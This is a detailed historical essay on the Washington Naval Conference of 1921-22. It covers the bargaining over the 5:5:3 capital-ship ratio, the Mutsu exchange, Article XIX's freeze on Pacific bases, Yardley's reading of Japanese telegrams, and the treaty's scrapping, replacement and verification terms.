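Counting strength at a later date could have produced a very different ratio. If Japan had built all eight ships, at the average size of its seven unfinished ones, and the United States had completed the 1916 programme and ordered nothing more, Japan would have had about 82 percent of American tonnage. That figure counts only these ships and the ones that Hughes let each country keep. This outcome was never likely, because Japan could scarcely afford the ships and the United States could have responded with another programme.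 But it explains how a Japanese officer could see the freeze as a loss, while Hughes, thinking of what American industry could add, saw 60 percent as generous to Japan.

Choosing a date in advance gives each country a reason to build as much as possible before the count. Hughes mostly avoided this problem. Governments had known since July that a conference was coming, but nobody could finish a battleship in four months, and he kept the details of his plan secret until he read them out. Yards could begin cruisers, destroyers, submarines and carriers more quickly, so he allowed countries to complete only those they had laid down by 11 November, the day before the speech.

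The same surprise would not work twice, because a government that expected existing strength to be counted had good reason to start building early. In 1922 a trade journal, now in the archive of Maritime History of the Great Lakes, published American naval intelligence figures on the smaller warships then under construction. They showed that Japan was building on a far larger scale than Britain, which had only eight under construction. The journal predicted that the next naval conference would take place in about 1929 and might also base its ratios on existing strength.

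In the autumn of 1921, the dispute was still about capital ships. The naval officers agreed on the figures but not on which ships to include, so further measurement could not settle it. By 5 December they had ended their meetings and returned the question to Hughes, Balfour and Katō Tomosaburō.

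## The bargain over 60 percent, the Mutsu and the Pacific bases

Katō Tomosaburō had probably decided to accept 60 percent before the naval experts' first meeting. Asada writes in Goldstein and Maurer that Hughes's opening speech left him "dumbfounded", and that he concluded at once that Japan had to agree. He gave Hughes no hint of this for almost three weeks, while he tried to find out whether the Americans would go above 60 percent and, once it was fairly clear they would not, what he could get in return for accepting it.

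### From 70 percent to 60

In mid-November Katō Tomosaburō accepted the American plan in principle and asked for changes in detail. According to The Spectator, he added that Japan had never claimed a navy equal to Britain's or America's and so had never contemplated an offensive war. With that remark he conceded that the ratio would be unequal and gave himself a basis for his first offer, 10:7, the proportion his navy considered just enough for defence.

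The Japanese delegates argued that Hughes's own rule, correctly applied, gave a ratio of 10:7. According to 1914-1918-online, they put the existing strengths of Britain, the United States and Japan at 147:100:70.5. These figures are fairly close to a count of completed ships that includes the Mutsu, but they also made the British fleet almost 50 percent larger than the American one, which Hughes could not accept.

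He had told Charles Warren, his ambassador in Tokyo, to "do the utmost" to stop Japan from insisting on a change. The State Department telegram calls the 10:6 ratio "essential". The Japanese delegation kept objecting. In a statement in late November, it complained that Japan had to scrap a battleship that was about to be launched while America kept the Maryland. The Spectator was unsympathetic and pointed out that America was scrapping its latest ship too.

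The quarrel was over very few ships. Under Hughes's ceilings, a 10:7 ratio would have given Japan 350,000 tons instead of 300,000, a difference of about one and a half battleships of the largest permitted size. A compromise at 10:6.5 would have added 25,000 tons, less than one such battleship.

By the end of November the experts were stuck, and on 1 December Katō Tomosaburō suggested to Balfour that the powers might agree to stop fortifying their islands in the Pacific. Balfour was a natural person to approach first. Capistrano argues that Britain mediated between the Americans and the Japanese throughout the conference, and that historians have overlooked this because British diplomats preferred to let the Americans appear to lead.

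The three men met the next day. Pell's *Memorandum of Conversation* preserves long extracts from the minutes, which a State Department colleague read aloud at a meeting in 1936. Katō Tomosaburō said he personally believed Japan was entitled to 70 percent. Tokyo had worked out the figure some time before, and both the government and parliament supported it. But he did not want to argue the technical case, which would probably lead nowhere. He wanted to know what he could tell people at home, "supposing we were willing to concede the 60 per cent". If he could not satisfy them, he said, the concession would rankle and spoil the good feeling he hoped the settlement would create.

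He then said that a four-power agreement on the Pacific, which the delegates were already discussing as a replacement for the Anglo-Japanese alliance, would help him greatly. So would an American promise not to add to the fortifications or naval bases in Guam, the Philippines and Hawaii. In return, Japan would leave Formosa (now Taiwan), the nearby Pescadores and Ōshima unfortified. He also said he could hardly justify scrapping the Mutsu. He warned that even with the promise on bases, he would have considerable difficulty accepting 60 percent.

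Katō Tomosaburō was close to conceding when he asked the other side to help him explain the concession, but he had not yet done so. According to the Navy General Board, a naval history website, the delegates had agreed on 5:5:3 by 30 November, but the minutes show that this date is too early. They also contain no offer of 10:6.5, so Katō seems to have gone straight from 70 percent to 60 percent with conditions.

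According to Pell, Hughes replied that he would consider a freeze on bases only if Japan accepted both the four-power agreement and the American naval plan, and only if the freeze bound every party. He said that the United States had already made large concessions in the plan and could not keep making more.

On 3 December he telegraphed Warren again. Warren saw Uchida Yasuya, the foreign minister, and reported in *The Ambassador in Japan (Warren) to the Secretary of State* that Uchida was keeping to a policy of yielding on the ratio as part of a general agreement that covered fortifications. The government then took the matter to its Diplomatic Advisory Council and, the next morning, to the Privy Council, the emperor's senior advisers. On 13 December the United States, Britain, Japan and France signed the Four-Power Treaty, which ended the Anglo-Japanese alliance and committed the four countries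 to respect one another's Pacific islands and to consult if a dispute arose.

Tokyo's acceptance of 60 percent had reached Washington the week before. The Australian Press Association reported that it was unconditional but came with an "earnest plea" for the Mutsu. "Unconditional" is hard to reconcile with what Uchida had told Warren, and the final settlement included the freeze on bases that Katō Tomosaburō had asked for.

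### Reading Tokyo's telegrams

Hughes also learned about Japan's position from a civilian bureau in New York that was reading the telegrams between Tokyo and its delegation. Herbert Yardley ran the bureau after the war, and the State Department and the army paid for it jointly. He had started as a State Department code clerk. According to the US Department of Defense, he persuaded telegraph operators in Washington to steal coded foreign messages for him to practise on, and in 1917 he wrote a hundred-page memorandum on how to break his own government's codes. The US Army credits his staff with deciphering or translating nearly 5,000 messages over the few months of the conference.

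The Japanese foreign ministry used codebooks in which short groups of letters stood for syllables and common words. Anyone with enough telegrams could look for recurring groups, guess a name or phrase that was likely to appear, and test the guess elsewhere. A conference suited this method well because the delegates sent many messages about the same few people, ships and numbers.

The most famous of these telegrams went from Tokyo to Washington on 28 November. In the version Yardley published in 1931, the foreign ministry told its delegates to avoid "any clash with Great Britain and America, particularly America". If they could not get 10:7, they should work for 10:6.5. If that failed, they could fall back on 10:6, but should try to get a guarantee that the powers would reduce their Pacific defences or at least leave them unchanged. The ministry also mentioned a fourth position, presumably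 10:6 without the guarantee, and told the delegates to avoid it as far as possible.

The NSA, the American codebreaking agency, says in its short history *Yardley and Yap* that the United States "out-negotiated" Japan because Yardley's bureau found out that Japan would settle for less than its delegates were asking. The U.S. Naval Institute makes a more modest claim, that the decoded cables confirmed what newspapers were already reporting from Tokyo.

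The modest version fits the dates better. Hughes had called 10:6 essential more than a week before Tokyo sent the telegram, and the figure was in the General Board's papers before the conference met. Katō Tomosaburō himself revealed the main fallback on 2 December, when he asked how he might justify 60 percent and named the bases as his condition. Soon afterwards Uchida openly told Warren much the same thing. Hughes would therefore have learned nearly everything important in the telegram within about a week even without Yardley.

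There is also little sign that he used the telegram to put pressure on Japan. If he had read all of it, he knew that Tokyo had a fallback position, and he could have refused the freeze on bases and waited, but he granted it. The telegram might even have encouraged him to do so. On 1 December he thought that the American people would probably refuse to "fetter themselves" over fortifications, and the next day he was willing to consider a mutual freeze. But Katō Tomosaburō's plea explains that change equally well.

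The strongest argument that the codebreaking mattered is that it helped Hughes hold firm. His alternative to an agreement was a building race, and the historian Thomas Buckley, in his chapter of Goldstein and Maurer, describes serious doubts within the Harding administration that Congress would pay for one. A Japanese government that understood this might have held out. Hughes learned from the telegram that Tokyo feared a clash with America and meant to give way, so he could wait without worrying that Japan would test him. Without it, he might conceivably have compromised at 10:6.5. That would have allowed Japan about 25,000 more tons of capital ships, which is probably the most that the codebreakers gained for him on the ratio.

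### One battleship and three ceilings

With the ratio settled, the Mutsu was the main obstacle. Hughes had put her on his list of unfinished ships to scrap. Katō Tomosaburō told him on 2 December that she had been practically complete for months, had steamed 500 miles under her own power, had entered commission two days before and was about to join the fleet. Public opinion in Japan would not accept her loss.

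The Mutsu was harder to concede than one ship among ten might have been, because Hughes had left each navy with a single ship of post-Jutland design. Japan's was the Nagato, the Mutsu's sister ship. If Japan kept both and nothing else changed, the smallest of the three fleets would have two of the newest ships and the others one each. On 12 December Hughes told Balfour and Katō Tomosaburō that if Japan kept the Mutsu, the United States and Britain would "have to build".

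The Navy General Board recounts the next three days from the notes of Maurice Hankey, secretary to the British delegation. On 13 December Hughes proposed to finish two American battleships, the Colorado and the Washington. Balfour objected that Britain had nothing to match them. He said the Hood's designers had begun before Jutland and altered her afterwards, and that she was by no means the ship they would have designed had they started after the battle. He asked to build two of the four huge battlecruisers Britain had just ordered, and offered to scrap more old ships to make room. Katō Tomosaburō had no instructions on the point but said he was willing to take the risk of agreeing.

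Hughes refused. The British ships would have been far larger than anything in the American fleet, and he had come to the conference seeking equality with Britain. He wanted to hold new British ships to 35,000 tons, the limit he had proposed for replacements. On 14 December Balfour offered to scrap four battleships with 13.5-inch guns in return for two ships of the larger design, and Hughes asked him to scrap the battlecruiser Tiger as well. Balfour then gave up the larger design and accepted two new ships within the limit. The next day Hughes read the agreement to a committee of the five main naval powers.

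| | United States | Britain | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added to the fleet | Colorado and West Virginia | Two new ships of up to 35,000 tons (later the Nelson and the Rodney) | Mutsu |
| Scrapped in exchange | Delaware and North Dakota | King George V, Ajax, Centurion and one other | Settsu |
| Ships to keep | 18, as before | 20 instead of 22 | 10, as before |
| Tonnage to keep, under the original plan | 501,000 | 604,000 | 300,000 |
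| Tonnage to keep, after the change | 526,000 | 582,000 | 313,000 |
| Ships of post-Jutland design | 3 | 3, counting the Hood | 2 |

Two ships on the lists changed between the December agreement and the signing of the treaty. The Americans finished the West Virginia instead of the Washington, because Hughes suggested completing the ship on which they had spent the most. The fourth old ship that Britain was to scrap was the Erin in the December agreement and the Thunderer in the treaty. Britain could keep all four until its new ships were ready.

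The exchange also raised the tonnage limits. Japan's originally proposed limit was 300,000 tons, but keeping the Mutsu instead of the much smaller Settsu brought its fleet to about 313,000. The negotiators therefore raised Japan's limit to a round 315,000. At 5:5:3, that required limits of 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain, 25,000 more than Hughes had proposed. The United States also needed the extra tonnage, because its two additional battleships had brought its fleet to about 526,000 tons.

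Japan's refusal to give up one new ship led the three powers to allow five, two of which had not yet been designed. In exchange they scrapped seven older ships, which left their navies with slightly fewer but more powerful ships. The change worsened Japan's ratio to America in post-Jutland ships from one to one to two to three, and its total tonnage stayed at almost exactly 60 percent of America's. But two to three was still better than 60 percent, and Japan could train and fight its two sister ships as a pair.

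The Mutsu was probably more useful to Katō Tomosaburō politically than at sea. *Japanese Peers More* (1921), in the Hokitika Guardian, reprinted a 17 December report by the Chicago Tribune's Tokyo correspondent that keeping the ship had made it impossible for the lower house to defeat Takahashi's government. But in the upper house, a group of peers who felt that Japan had lost too much prestige was already forming to bring the cabinet down. Katō sounded pleased in public. In a statement now in the National Library of New Zealand's newspaper archive, he noted that the powers had reached agreement in under five weeks and said of the Japanese delegation that "we have never bargained".

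### Article XIX

The freeze on bases became Article XIX of the treaty. Katō Tomosaburō was the first to ask for it at the conference, on his government's instructions. According to Pell, a State Department official who went through the unpublished minutes in 1936 concluded that the United States had agreed largely as a concession to Japan.

Hughes had first suggested a looser arrangement. On 1 December he distinguished between a naval base, which might serve an attack, and guns that only defended an island. He proposed that the United States and Japan notify each other before fortifying anything in the Pacific, and that the country notified could then end the whole naval agreement. If Americans insisted on fortifying Guam, Japan would be free to build ships. The plan neatly linked ships and bases, but it would have left Japan with a poor remedy. Its only response to an American base would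 have been to start a naval race, and it was accepting the ratio partly because it could not afford one.

The agreement of 15 December contained a real freeze but left out Hawaii, which Katō Tomosaburō had wanted to include. It also exempted Australia, New Zealand and "Japan proper". The governments then spent more than a month arguing over which islands "Japan proper" covered. Tokyo wanted to count the Bonins and Amami-Ōshima as part of it, although Katō himself had apparently offered Ōshima on 1 December. The *Arms Conference* cable on Papers Past did not report until 30 January that Japan's general approval had arrived. The final text divided the Pacific as follows.

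| | Frozen | Free to fortify |
|---|---|---|
| United States | The Philippines, Guam, the Aleutians and other Pacific islands | Hawaii, the Panama Canal Zone, and the coasts of Alaska and the mainland with their nearby islands |
| Britain | Hong Kong and Pacific islands east of 110 degrees east | Singapore, Australia, New Zealand and the islands off Canada |
| Japan | The Kuriles, Bonins, Amami-Ōshima, Ryukyus, Formosa and the Pescadores | The main home islands |

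The British line left out Singapore, at about 104 degrees east, which suited Britain because its government had decided in June 1921 to build a fleet base there. The list omits Japan's largest recent gains, the former German islands north of the equator, because Japan held them under a League of Nations mandate that already forbade it to fortify them.

In the frozen territories, no power could build new fortifications or naval bases, strengthen coast defences, or enlarge the facilities for repairing and maintaining ships, though they could replace worn-out guns and equipment. The limit on repair facilities mattered most for a war. Battleships needed regular maintenance, and one damaged in a battle or torpedo attack might need a large dry dock. The United States had no dock west of Hawaii that could take its heaviest ships. A damaged American battleship off the Philippines would have had to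 sail more than 4,500 nautical miles to Pearl Harbor, while a Japanese one could be home in a few days.

The American rule of thumb that a fleet lost 10 percent of its strength for every 1,000 nautical miles it sailed roughly shows how much this mattered. An American fleet of 100 ships that sailed from Pearl Harbor to the Philippines would arrive with the strength of 55. If it could first refit at a finished base on Guam, about 1,500 miles from the Philippines, it would arrive with the strength of 85. The table applies Lanchester's square law to these figures, treating lost strength as lost ships.

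| American fleet | Against a Japanese fleet of 60 | Against a Japanese fleet of 70 |
|---|---|---|
| From Pearl Harbor (55 arrive) | Japan wins with 24 left | Japan wins with 43 left |
| From a finished base on Guam (85 arrive) | United States wins with 60 left | United States wins with 48 left |

On these assumptions, the outcome of the battle depends on whether the United States has a base on Guam, not on the ten points of ratio. Japan does better with 60 percent and no American base there than with 70 percent and a base. The exact numbers are unreliable because the rule of thumb was crude and the result depends on where the fleets meet, but the comparison is fairly robust. A base on Guam saves the attacker about 3,000 miles of wear, which is equivalent to 30 ships in every hundred, while the dispute over the ratio concerned only ten. According to Asada, Katō Tomosaburō also considered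 the American bases in the Philippines and Guam more important to Pacific strategy than "hairsplitting" over ratios.

American officers also saw the handicap that Article XIX imposed on their Pacific bases. In 1920 the Joint Army and Navy Board, which coordinated the two services' planning, had called for Guam to become the main fortified base beyond Hawaii. Braisted writes in Goldstein and Maurer that Article XIX was the "really stunning provision" of the treaty for American naval men. They eventually defended the 5:5:3 ratio, but they struggled until the Second World War to overcome the handicap on bases. Some retired officers publicly charged that the treaty meant "the eclipse of American sea power", as the U.S. Naval Institute quotes them, and argued that Article XIX had crippled the navy's ability to protect the Philippines or defeat Japan. Others distrusted the politics of the settlement.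 Teaching American History's *A Naval View of the Washington Treaties* (1922) reprints an article that linked the Four-Power Treaty to a British ambition, then a century old, to draw the United States into an alliance.

Serving officers looked for ways around the clause. In May 1922 the Joint Board ruled that Article XIX placed no limit on mobile forces on land or at sea. Within two years the navy had drawn up a secret plan for a mobile base, including floating dry docks, to set up in the Philippines or elsewhere in the western Pacific. But the navy had shortages that the article had not caused. It did not have the docks, and when Roosevelt asked whether it was ready to relieve the Philippines, the planners reported that it also lacked 40 cruisers, 48 submarines, five water-distilling ships and more than half of the men it needed.

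How much the United States gave up depends on whether it would ever have built the bases. It had held the Philippines and Guam since 1898, but the navy had never obtained enough money for a main base in either. The war planners of 1919 and 1920 expected Japan to capture both long before the fleet could arrive. In 1936, when Washington was considering whether to renew the freeze, Admiral William Standley, the head of the navy, called it absurd to talk of fortifying the Philippines after failing to do so for 38 years, and General Stanley Embick thought the islands indefensible. Their evidence is not entirely independent of the treaty, which had forbidden new works for fourteen years, but the record before 1922 is much the same.

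Hughes gave up little by agreeing to the freeze, because Congress had declined to pay for the bases. Katō Tomosaburō told him that every report of new fortifications on the American islands alarmed Japan. A treaty promise protected Japan much better than Congress's reluctance to spend, which might not last. This was probably the best trade of the negotiation, because each side received something it valued more than the other did.

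### The two Katōs

On 27 December Katō Tomosaburō explained his decision in a memorandum for Ide Kenji, the vice-minister running the navy in his absence. Katō dictated it in Washington to Hori Teikichi, a commander who supported him.

He argued that national defence was not the business of military men alone, because it depended on the strength of the whole nation, above all on industry, trade and money. Japan had fought Russia in 1904 and 1905 largely on foreign loans. A modern war would cost far more, and the only country that could lend Japan the money was the United States. Japan could not borrow that money if the United States was the enemy, so war with America was impossible. Japan therefore had to keep the peace through diplomacy and content itself with armaments "commensurate with its national strength", in Asada's translation.

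He compared the 60 percent ratio with what would happen if the conference failed, and did not claim that it was a good ratio. The Americans could pay for further programmes after the current one, while Japan would have trouble even finishing the eight-eight fleet, so the gap would grow. He had been making a similar argument for years. In February 1919 he told a Diet committee that it was a "foregone conclusion" that Japan would not be up to competing with the United States.

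The argument about money is hard to fault, and it is more convincing because Katō Tomosaburō, who made it, had persuaded the cabinet to accept the eight-eight fleet. The comparison with an unlimited race is more open to question. Buckley gives an estimate that if all three countries had completed their existing programmes and stopped, the ratio in 1928 would have been 10:11:9 for the United States, Britain and Japan, leaving Japan with 90 percent of American strength. But that required Japan to pay for all its ships and Congress to order no more, and Katō expected neither.

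Katō Kanji, his chief naval adviser at the conference, also started from America's wealth but drew the opposite conclusion. He argued that the United States could manage with a small navy in peacetime because its industry could build warships quickly once a war began. A "have-not" country could not catch up later, so it needed a large fleet from the first day and had to win before American industrial output decided the war. By this reasoning, even equal limits would favour the United States, and a 60 percent ratio for Japan would add to that advantage.

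This argument has some force. The navies had learned in the previous war how long a battleship took to build, but over several years a rich country could still add far more ships than a poor one. His reasoning also fitted Japan's war plan, which depended on a single decisive battle near home. But it did not explain how Japan would pay for a fleet of the size he wanted, or why the United States would not respond while Japan built it. Katō Tomosaburō replied that the same American industry could win the race before a war as easily as it could win the war.

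Besides his concern about money, Katō Kanji held that Japan, as a sovereign nation, had an inherent right to equality, a ratio of 10:10, so 70 percent was already its greatest possible concession. He thought the Americans were dictating an unequal treaty to replace Japan's supremacy in the Far East with their own. When the British sided with them, he complained of "Anglo-American oppression". Katō Tomosaburō cabled Tokyo that such coercion was "a fantasy" that had never occurred to the delegates.

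Asada describes how Katō Kanji went behind his chief's back and ordered the telegraph officer to send his objections directly to the Naval General Staff. His ally Captain Suetsugu Nobumasa had written them for him. The appeal failed. Katō Tomosaburō communicated directly with Ide through Captain Nomura Kichisaburō, the only officer he allowed to handle his most secret messages. He had also already won over the government and Fleet Admiral Tōgō Heihachirō, the victor of Tsushima, whose opinion carried more weight in the navy than any staff study.

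Overruling the professionals in this way was unusual in Japan, where officers and officials normally worked towards a consensus before announcing a decision. Katō Tomosaburō succeeded because he was the navy minister, an admiral on active service and the chief delegate, and because few officers dared to defy him. He tried to persuade Katō Kanji and, when that failed, silenced him. Katō Tomosaburō was also ill with colon cancer, and the strain of the conference made his condition worse.

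On the day Japan accepted 60 percent, a witness saw Katō Kanji in tears, shouting, "As far as I am concerned, war with America starts now." He complained of severe head pains as the conference was ending, and went home four days before the main party.

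## What the treaty fixed and what each country gave up

The delegates signed the naval treaty on 6 February 1922. The official British print, HM Stationery Office's *Treaty Between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States* (1924), contains no ratio. Article IV gives only tonnages, 525,000 each for the United States and the British Empire and 315,000 for Japan. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Disarmament in Perspective* (1968) says the idea of ratios came from unofficial reporting of the conference and that the principals never used it in their debates. That cannot be right, because Katō Tomosaburō spoke of conceding 60 percent when he met Hughes and Balfour on 2 December 1921.

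France and Italy each received 175,000 tons, or 1.67 on the same scale. Writers often give 1.75 instead, which fits Hughes's original ceiling of 500,000 tons. Neither country had to scrap any ships immediately, and both could begin new ones in 1927.

### The building holiday and the replacement schedule

No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry a gun larger than 16 inches. This was well below what the navies had been planning. Salmond (1922), in *Conference on the Limitation of Armaments*, his report to the New Zealand government as its delegate, puts the four British battlecruisers at almost 50,000 tons and £10 million each. (Hughes had counted them at 43,000 tons.)

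The powers also agreed not to start building any capital ships for ten years from 12 November 1921, with several exceptions. Britain could start its two new ships immediately, the United States could finish two of the West Virginia class, and any country could replace a ship it lost by accident. Salmond said the exceptions were so large that a replacement schedule had taken the place of this building holiday.

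The schedule kept Hughes's replacement age of twenty years and let a country start building the replacement after seventeen. The treaty's tables list the ships to be scrapped each year. From 1931 to 1939 Britain and the United States would each lay down fifteen ships, one or two a year, and Japan nine, one a year. By 1942 each fleet would consist entirely of ships built under the schedule. At the maximum of 35,000 tons each, fifteen ships come to 525,000 tons and nine to 315,000, the ceilings in Article IV.

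In the meantime, the powers could modify their old ships only to defend them against aircraft and submarines. They could add up to 3,000 tons per ship in deck armour or in bulges along the hull to absorb torpedo explosions. The eighteen American ships could add 54,000 tons in total, more than the weight of a new battleship. Britain, the United States and Japan could not thicken side armour or fit bigger main guns, except for work Britain had already begun on the Renown.

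### The balance on the first day

The tonnage limits in Article IV applied to replacement ships. A separate list of named ships determined each country's starting fleet, and these fleets were not in a 5:5:3 ratio. The table below begins with the lists and then follows the replacement schedule, assuming every new ship has the full 35,000 tons. The number of ships is in brackets.

| | United States | Britain | Japan | Ratio |
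|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ships kept at the start | 500,650 (18) | 580,450 (22) | 301,320 (10) | 5 : 5.8 : 3.0 |
| After the American and British additions, due by 1925 | 525,850 (18) | 558,950 (20) | 301,320 (10) | 5 : 5.3 : 2.9 |
| End of 1934, as scheduled | 526,200 (17) | 528,950 (18) | 308,820 (10) | 5 : 5.0 : 2.9 |
| End of 1936, as scheduled | 496,200 (15) | 469,700 (15) | 296,320 (9) | 5 : 4.7 : 3.0 |
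| End of 1942, as scheduled | 525,000 (15) | 525,000 (15) | 315,000 (9) | 5 : 5 : 3 |

Britain began with 16 percent more tonnage than the United States and would still have had 6 percent more once both had finished their permitted ships. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency says the Americans won parity only "in principle". If everyone had kept to the schedule, the two fleets would have been nearly equal in 1934. Britain would then have fallen slightly behind for a few years, because many of its old ships were due for scrapping at about the same time. All three navies would have reached their ceilings together only in 1942, six years after the treaty could first expire.

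Japan started at 60 percent of American tonnage and would have fallen to 57 percent when the Americans finished their two ships. The December agreement had rated the same ten Japanese ships at about 313,000 tons, which would have kept Japan near 60 percent. The treaty lists them at 301,320 tons, so the drafters evidently changed some of the ratings.

Differences of this size deserve little weight, because the three countries measured displacement differently. The treaty's common definition applied to new ships, while completed ships kept their national figures. *Smaller Navies*, a December 1921 cable in Papers Past, reported that 35,000 tons by the British method equalled 37,000 by the American. If that conversion held for the whole British fleet, Britain started with about 614,000 American tons, and the opening ratio of American to British tonnage was 5 to 6.1.

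The powers did not follow the schedule as written. In the London treaty of 1930 (reproduced in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*), they gave up their right to lay down the ships due between 1931 and 1936, except those that France and Italy could have begun in 1927 and 1929.

### Ships and tons

The first three rows are based on the ships listed in the treaty's scrapping tables, and the figures for tonnage given up come from Arms Control Wonk's *Naval Treaties* (2012).

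| | United States | Britain | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old ships to scrap at once | 15 | 20 | 10 |
| Old ships to scrap once new ones were ready | 2 | 4 | none |
| New ships cancelled | 13 | 4, none laid down | 6, plus 8 only planned |
| Tons given up | 771,000 | 591,000 | 415,000 |
| Tons kept, after the permitted additions | 525,850 | 558,950 | 301,320 |
| Share given up | 59% | 51% | 58% |

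The tonnages are approximate. The Japanese figure is Hughes's opening total minus the Mutsu, and it seems to leave out the Settsu, a ship of about 21,000 tons that Japan scrapped to keep the Mutsu. Even so, the United States and Japan gave up about the same share of their fleets, and Britain gave up a somewhat smaller share.

New ships accounted for nearly three-quarters of the tonnage that the United States gave up and about 60 percent of Japan's, but less than 30 percent of Britain's. The US Navy could keep only three of the sixteen capital ships that Congress approved in 1916 as battleships. Japan could keep two of the sixteen in its eight-eight programme, the Nagato and the Mutsu.

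Each country could convert two ships due to be scrapped into aircraft carriers of up to 33,000 tons each, an exception the drafters justified as a way to save money. The United States converted the battlecruisers Lexington and Saratoga. Japan chose the Amagi and the Akagi, but substituted the Kaga after an earthquake wrecked the Amagi in 1923.

### What the tonnage leaves out

Britain mainly gave up rank. It had been the leading naval power for a century, and it now accepted parity with the United States. Salmond, a judge, observed that the powers could have based their shares on need, which would have given Britain the larger navy, or on financial capacity, which would have given the United States the larger one. The treaty used existing strength, which gave a result between the two. Parity therefore left Britain with less than its admirals thought the empire required, but it was a fairly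 good bargain given what Britain could afford.

The treaty also meant some sentimental loss for the dominions. The scrapping list included the battlecruisers Australia and New Zealand, the second of which was a gift from New Zealand's government and people. Salmond expected "natural regret" at home and reported that the Admiralty would send some relics of the ship.

In return, Britain avoided a race it expected to lose and kept the largest fleet for about a decade. It could also build two entirely new battleships, the only ones that any of the three powers could start before 1931. In October 1922 the journalist Hector Bywater published the ships' size and armament. According to an American report reprinted in the U.S. Naval Institute's *Professional Notes*, naval experts in Washington believed the ships would give Britain a "very decided 'edge'" for years.

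The United States gave up a lead it had not yet built. If each country had finished the capital ships it had on order in November 1921 and kept the others that Hughes's proposal allowed, the American fleet would have been about 44 percent larger than the British one. The United States accepted eventual equality instead. It also lost much of what it had already spent on its unfinished ships, though Congress had given little sign that it would pay to finish them.

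The American gains were more certain. The United States got parity with Britain without having to build for it, a legal limit on Japanese capital ships, and the end of the Anglo-Japanese alliance.

Japan accepted third place in a public treaty. It abandoned the building programme that its navy had spent more than a decade trying to fund, and it lost its only ally. But the treaty stopped thirteen American ships that Japan could not have matched, and it freed a large part of Japan's budget. Arms Control Wonk quotes the historian Arthur Tiedemann, who concluded that the treaty secured the home territories of both Japan and the United States. Japan's fleet, 40 percent smaller than the American fleet, could hardly invade the eastern Pacific, and Article XIX hampered American operations in the western Pacific.

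### The Four-Power Treaty in place of the alliance

Under the Four-Power Treaty of December 1921, if diplomacy could not settle a dispute between two members over their Pacific islands, they would invite the other two to a joint conference. If an outside power threatened the islands, the members would "communicate with one another fully and frankly" about what to do. Article IV ended the Anglo-Japanese alliance when all four had ratified the treaty, on 17 August 1923.

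This treaty did not oblige any signatory to fight for another. The United States ratified it with a reservation that it contained "no commitment to armed force, no alliance", and no duty to join in any defence. Salmond called it a treaty of consultation and co-operation, and stressed that the old alliance had carried an obligation of military or naval action. The U.S. Naval Institute calls the new treaty "face-saving".

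Britain and Japan gave up more in this exchange than the United States, which lost only its freedom to ignore a request for a conference. Britain now had to protect its Asian possessions with a fleet based mostly in Europe and a planned base at Singapore. Japan probably lost more than Britain, because a promise of talks among four countries would not stop the other three from agreeing with one another.

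The Japanese government also worried about how the treaty's wording affected its standing. As signed, the treaty covered the main islands of Japan along with the colonies and dependencies of the other powers. After a public discussion, the Japanese asked to exclude their main islands so that the treaty would cover only their outlying possessions, as it did for the United States. The four powers signed a supplementary treaty making this change on 6 February 1922. Australia and New Zealand remained covered.

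The Four-Power Treaty ran for ten years, after which any member could leave on twelve months' notice. It was legally separate from the naval treaty, so either could end without ending the other.

### Ships without a total limit

Hughes had proposed to apply his proportions to every kind of warship, but besides capital ships he succeeded only with aircraft carriers. The carrier ceilings were 135,000 tons each for the United States and Britain and 81,000 for Japan, which was exactly 5:5:3 but almost 70 percent above his original figures. Carriers were so new that the treaty classed all those existing or under construction as experimental and let their owners replace them at any age. The ratio therefore limited future growth in carriers without requiring any cuts.

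The treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and guns of up to 8 inches, but it did not limit how many cruisers a country could build. It also set no limit on the total tonnage of destroyers or submarines, and no limits on aircraft.

The main obstacle was the submarine. Britain wanted to abolish submarines, and when that failed, it refused to limit the smaller ships that hunted them. Salmond reports that the British delegation supported this with figures from the war. On average, only nine or ten German submarines had been operating near the British coast at any one time, but Britain had needed at least 3,000 vessels to deal with them. A ratio between the British and American destroyer fleets would have been useless to Britain if the number of destroyers it needed depended on how many submarines a third country built.

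France made a more general objection when it ratified the treaty, declaring that the ratios for capital ships and carriers did not reflect the relative importance of each country's maritime interests and could not be extended to other classes of ship. The five powers signed a separate treaty banning submarine attacks on merchant ships and the use of poison gas, but it never came into force.

Salmond already saw a weakness in the treaty, because it stopped the development of the battleship but left countries free to improve aircraft, which he thought might become the battleship's most formidable enemy. The American navy secretary, Edwin Denby, had a more immediate worry about his navy's position in fast cruisers, carriers, seagoing submarines and aircraft. He drew attention to it in a report of December 1922, summarised in Papers Past's *Naval Armaments*, though he said his department was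 satisfied with the capital-ship ratio.

### Checking without inspectors

The treaty created no inspection body. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency found no sign that the negotiators had considered one, for this or any later naval treaty. The powers relied on good faith and on their naval attachés, the officers posted to embassies abroad. If a country was caught breaking the terms, the usual remedy was for the others to stop observing them.

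Several rules made compliance easier to check. A country disposing of a ship had to sink it, break it up or convert it into a target, and it could keep only one target ship at a time. Within six months of the treaty's entry into force, it had to strip each condemned ship of its guns, turrets, fire-control equipment, ammunition and wireless, and remove either the side armour and conning tower or the main engines. It had to finish destroying the ship within eighteen months of the same date. An attaché could see from outside a ship that its guns and turrets were gone. A country also could not keep an old ship by delaying completion of its replacement, because it had to begin disarming the old ship within four years of laying the new one's keel.

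For each new capital ship or carrier, the builder had to send the other signatories the dates that Hughes had proposed to share, along with the ship's displacement and its length, width and draught at the waterline. These dimensions allowed a rough check on the declared tonnage. Multiplying them in feet gives the volume of a box around the underwater hull. The ship's displacement is that volume divided by 35, the number of cubic feet of seawater in a ton, times the share of the box that the hull fills. A ship 700 feet long and 106 feet wide, with a draught of 30 feet, would displace about 35,000 tons if it filled 55 percent of the box, and about 38,000 if it filled 60 percent. An attaché with the true dimensions could therefore detect a ship of 45,000 tons, but would probably miss one that was 3,000 tons too heavy.

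The United States, Japan and Britain all began carrying out the treaty before it came into force in August 1923. Parliaments and newspapers supplied much of the remaining information about their progress. In March, Leo Amery, the British navy minister, told the House of Commons that the United States had stopped work on eleven capital ships, sold two old ones for breaking up and dismantled five more (Hansard, 1923). He said Japan had stopped work on two ships, removed the guns from five and taken eight out of service. By August, Japan had disarmed nine obsolete ships, and Britain had made eighteen unfit for war and sold seventeen of them, according to the U.S. Navy Department's summary in Utah Digital Newspapers' *Turning Battleships Into Scrap-Heaps*.

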